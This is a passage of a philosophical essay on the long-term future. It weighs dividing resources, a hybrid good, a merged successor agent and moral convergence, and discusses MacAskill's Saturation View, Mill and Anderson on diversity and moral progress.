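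The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes a more careful historical case in *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014). After the abolition of slavery, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with systems of free labour. Anderson argues that freed people's disputes over the terms of their work were critical in shaping what others understood freedom to mean. She also argues that societies are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone affected can help design such experiments and interpret the results.

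Some of those affected can't take part. Forethought notes that people kill about 200 million chickens a day, and that chickens can't organise or strike. Future designers might also create digital minds that never complain about serving others. Many independent communities could all make the same mistake about such beings, and their experiments might not reveal it.

### Variety as good in itself

In the arguments so far, diversity is useful as a means to something else. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by Will MacAskill that grew out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, argues that variety among good lives is also valuable for its own sake. MacAskill compares two worlds with the same enormous number of people. In one, everyone has a very good life, and hardly any two lives are alike. In the other, everyone is an exact copy of the happiest person in the first world.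 He thinks the varied world is better.

Most theories of population ethics, which rank worlds by who lives in them and how well, imply the opposite. Raising everyone in the varied world to the welfare level of its happiest person seems to improve that world. The improved world has the same welfare levels as the world of copies, so a theory based only on those levels must rank the two equally. Therefore, on such a theory, the world of copies is better than the original varied world. MacAskill avoids this conclusion by denying that welfare levels are all that matters.

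The choice could become practical if people learn to make digital minds. They could search for the mind that produces the most happiness from a given amount of energy, then fill the universe with copies of it.

MacAskill supports his view partly by asking what people would want within a single life. Given an extremely long life, most would probably choose many wonderful experiences over one perfect moment repeated forever, even if they could never get bored. He also argues that being the first to reach the South Pole seems a greater achievement than being the thousandth. Sceptics can reply that variety seems good only because it helps people discover things or hedges against error. MacAskill accepts both points but still finds the world of copies worse. Some of his readers don't, and he admits his theory probably won't persuade them.

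He illustrates the theory with a three-by-three grid of squares, each standing for a type of experience. The middle square is for experiences that are barely good or bad. Any other experience divides its welfare equally among its own square and the squares that touch it. A square that receives a total of *x* units of good experience has a value of *x*/(*x* + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it.

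Suppose a world has 72 units of welfare, all from one type of experience at the middle of an edge. Each of six squares then gets 12 units. The world's value is 6 × 12/13, or about 5.5, and no amount of extra welfare of the same type could raise it to 6. If the 72 units are instead spread evenly over the eight outer types, the value is about 7.9 out of a possible 9. Even half as much welfare, spread the same way, would be worth about 7.1.

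In the full version of this theory, the second copy of a happy life is worth almost as much as the first, and the value of further copies falls noticeably only when there are very many. But MacAskill suggests in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* that a future full of joyful and diverse human lives could still achieve only a small fraction of what is possible if it contained no alien or AI forms of life.

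The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from the world of copies to the varied world makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. MacAskill replies that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake must accept such trade-offs too. He adds that a person who chooses a varied life also gives up some perfect moments. But that person enjoys the whole varied life, and nobody enjoys a whole varied universe, so the comparison works only for people who accept MacAskill's further suggestion that the boundaries between persons don't matter morally.

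This argument supports variety of outcomes, but it may count against having many independent decision-makers. If everyone looks separately for the best possible life, they may all choose the same one. MacAskill therefore suggests that variety could be a moral public good, which people would have to coordinate to produce. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to treating variety as a range of options for someone to fill in. It argues that variety is valuable because people discover what is worth caring about by living their own lives. A planner who assigned a way of life to each of a hundred societies would satisfy MacAskill's theory without producing the kind of variety that the paper values.

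### Does diversity protect bad values?

A world that preserved every value system would preserve those of slave owners and torturers. Few people would regret that abolishing slavery left fewer kinds of society. Dividing resources among ten groups also makes it more likely that at least one of them will do something terrible.

None of these arguments requires preserving every value or way of life. MacAskill's principle concerns a wide range of excellent lives, so it gives no reason to preserve miserable ones. Mill wanted freedom for different ways of life only "short of injury to others". He also defended bad opinions more strongly than bad conduct, and a society can let people argue for slavery while preventing them from owning slaves. An argument for people holding diverse values therefore does not necessarily support diverse outcomes.

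Mill's limit is harder to apply when people disagree about who can be injured. Victoria thinks that eating meat injures others, but Paul doesn't. Any version of the limit must either protect animals or leave them out, so none is neutral between their values. The parties to a division of the universe would have to settle at least some of these questions first. For example, they might agree that nobody may create minds that suffer, and leave everything else open.

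MacAskill's theory has a related difficulty. If suffering saturates as happiness does, adding more of one kind of suffering hardly matters in a world that already contains a huge amount of it. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers it the strongest argument against his view. If only happiness saturates, a small chance of enormous suffering can outweigh a near-certain paradise, which he also finds hard to accept. Someone can believe that variety makes a good world better without adopting either version, but would still need a way to weigh that variety against suffering.

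### Comparing the four outcomes

| Outcome | Differences left to trade on | Protection against moral error | Experiments in living | Variety of good lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided resources | Many | Strong | Many | Likely but not certain |
| One hybrid good everywhere | Some, but the deal has used the main gains | Weak while the deal lasts | Few | Low |
| One merged agent | None between the founders | Depends on a goal chosen in advance | Only those the agent allows | High if the goal rewards it |
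| Convergence | Few | Depends on how people came to agree | Possible, but fewer people want them | Uncertain |

Dividing the resources does best by most criteria, as long as the parties agree on some limits. Its main weaknesses are that it gives up the benefits of a hybrid good and that people may choose similar lives without meaning to.

If a hybrid good is a mistake according to the correct moral view, the parties make that mistake everywhere, though they can try something else if their agreement lets them leave. They could also set aside a few star systems for experiments from the start, and each party would give up little by doing so.

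Convergence scores better on Pelc's measure, since people who agree don't have to compensate each other for anything. But reflection may never produce full agreement. Forethought gives the example of people who value pleasant experience and people who value getting what one wants. Both support better health care today, but with more advanced technology, the first group might design minds in permanent, undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any desires to satisfy. The second group would see little value in such minds. If such groups still disagree after honest discussion, trade may be their best option.

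### Why a merger can end moral inquiry

An efficient trade can lead to the same use of each galaxy as a merger with suitable weights. The difference between trading and merging matters when someone learns something new.

Suppose a merged agent values variety and builds a hundred different societies. People in one of them realise that their digital servants suffer, and they persuade the other ninety-nine. If the societies controlled their own resources, each could free its servants. But the merged agent controls everything, and it will act only if its goal already gives weight to the servants' suffering or to what the inhabitants want, so the inhabitants' moral conclusions may have no effect. Shifting the agent's weight towards the founder who predicted events better would not help either.

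The founders could instead tell the successor to do whatever is best and let it work out what that is. Philosophers call this aiming at the good *de dicto*, as opposed to aiming at particular things one thinks are good. Such a successor could keep learning, and it might simulate millions of debates between people with different ideals. Mill hoped teachers would invent something similar for questions where real opponents had disappeared.

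Yet Mill also criticized the formal debates of medieval universities because students, though they had to understand both sides, took their premises from authority. A successor that began with a mistaken idea of good moral reasoning might likewise carry that mistake into every debate it ran, and nobody outside it would have the resources to act on a different answer. The founders might also refuse such a merger, because neither could tell how much of what it valued would survive.

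### Convergence through reasons and convergence through pressure

Two groups can end up with the same view because one heard a good argument or because one needed the other's business. The results may look identical, but only the argument gives outsiders a reason to think the view is right.

Suppose an argument persuades people 80 per cent of the time if its conclusion is true and 30 per cent of the time if it is false. Their agreement then multiplies the odds that the conclusion is true by about 2.7. If two groups consider the argument independently and both accept it, the odds are multiplied by about 7. But if a powerful trading partner can get people to adopt a view 80 per cent of the time whether or not it is true, their agreement is no evidence for it. The second group's agreement also adds little evidence if both groups rely on the same AI adviser, because one flaw in the adviser could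 have misled them both.

Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, similarly suggests judging a moral change by the process that produced it. Our approval of the result doesn't show that the change was progress, since our own views come from the same history. We have some reason to trust a new view if people reached it by discovering something or overcoming a bias. We have less reason to trust a change like the Mormons giving up polygamy under pressure, because the same pressure would probably have worked just as well against a harmless practice.

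Pressure can still spread a view that is right, as when Britain pushed other countries to abolish slavery. It can also help people reason better. The freed people in Anderson's case had to fight over their working conditions before others would take their experience seriously. A threat can make people pay attention to evidence or make them stop asking questions, and a single campaign may have both effects.

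Even agreement reached for good reasons has a drawback. Mill thought we could almost measure human well-being by the number of important truths that people no longer dispute. But he also thought that people stop thinking about a question once they consider it settled, and eventually forget why they believe the answer. A community that has reached agreement would therefore benefit from leaving a few dissenters with enough resources to live by their own ideas, even if everyone else is confident that the dissenters are wrong.
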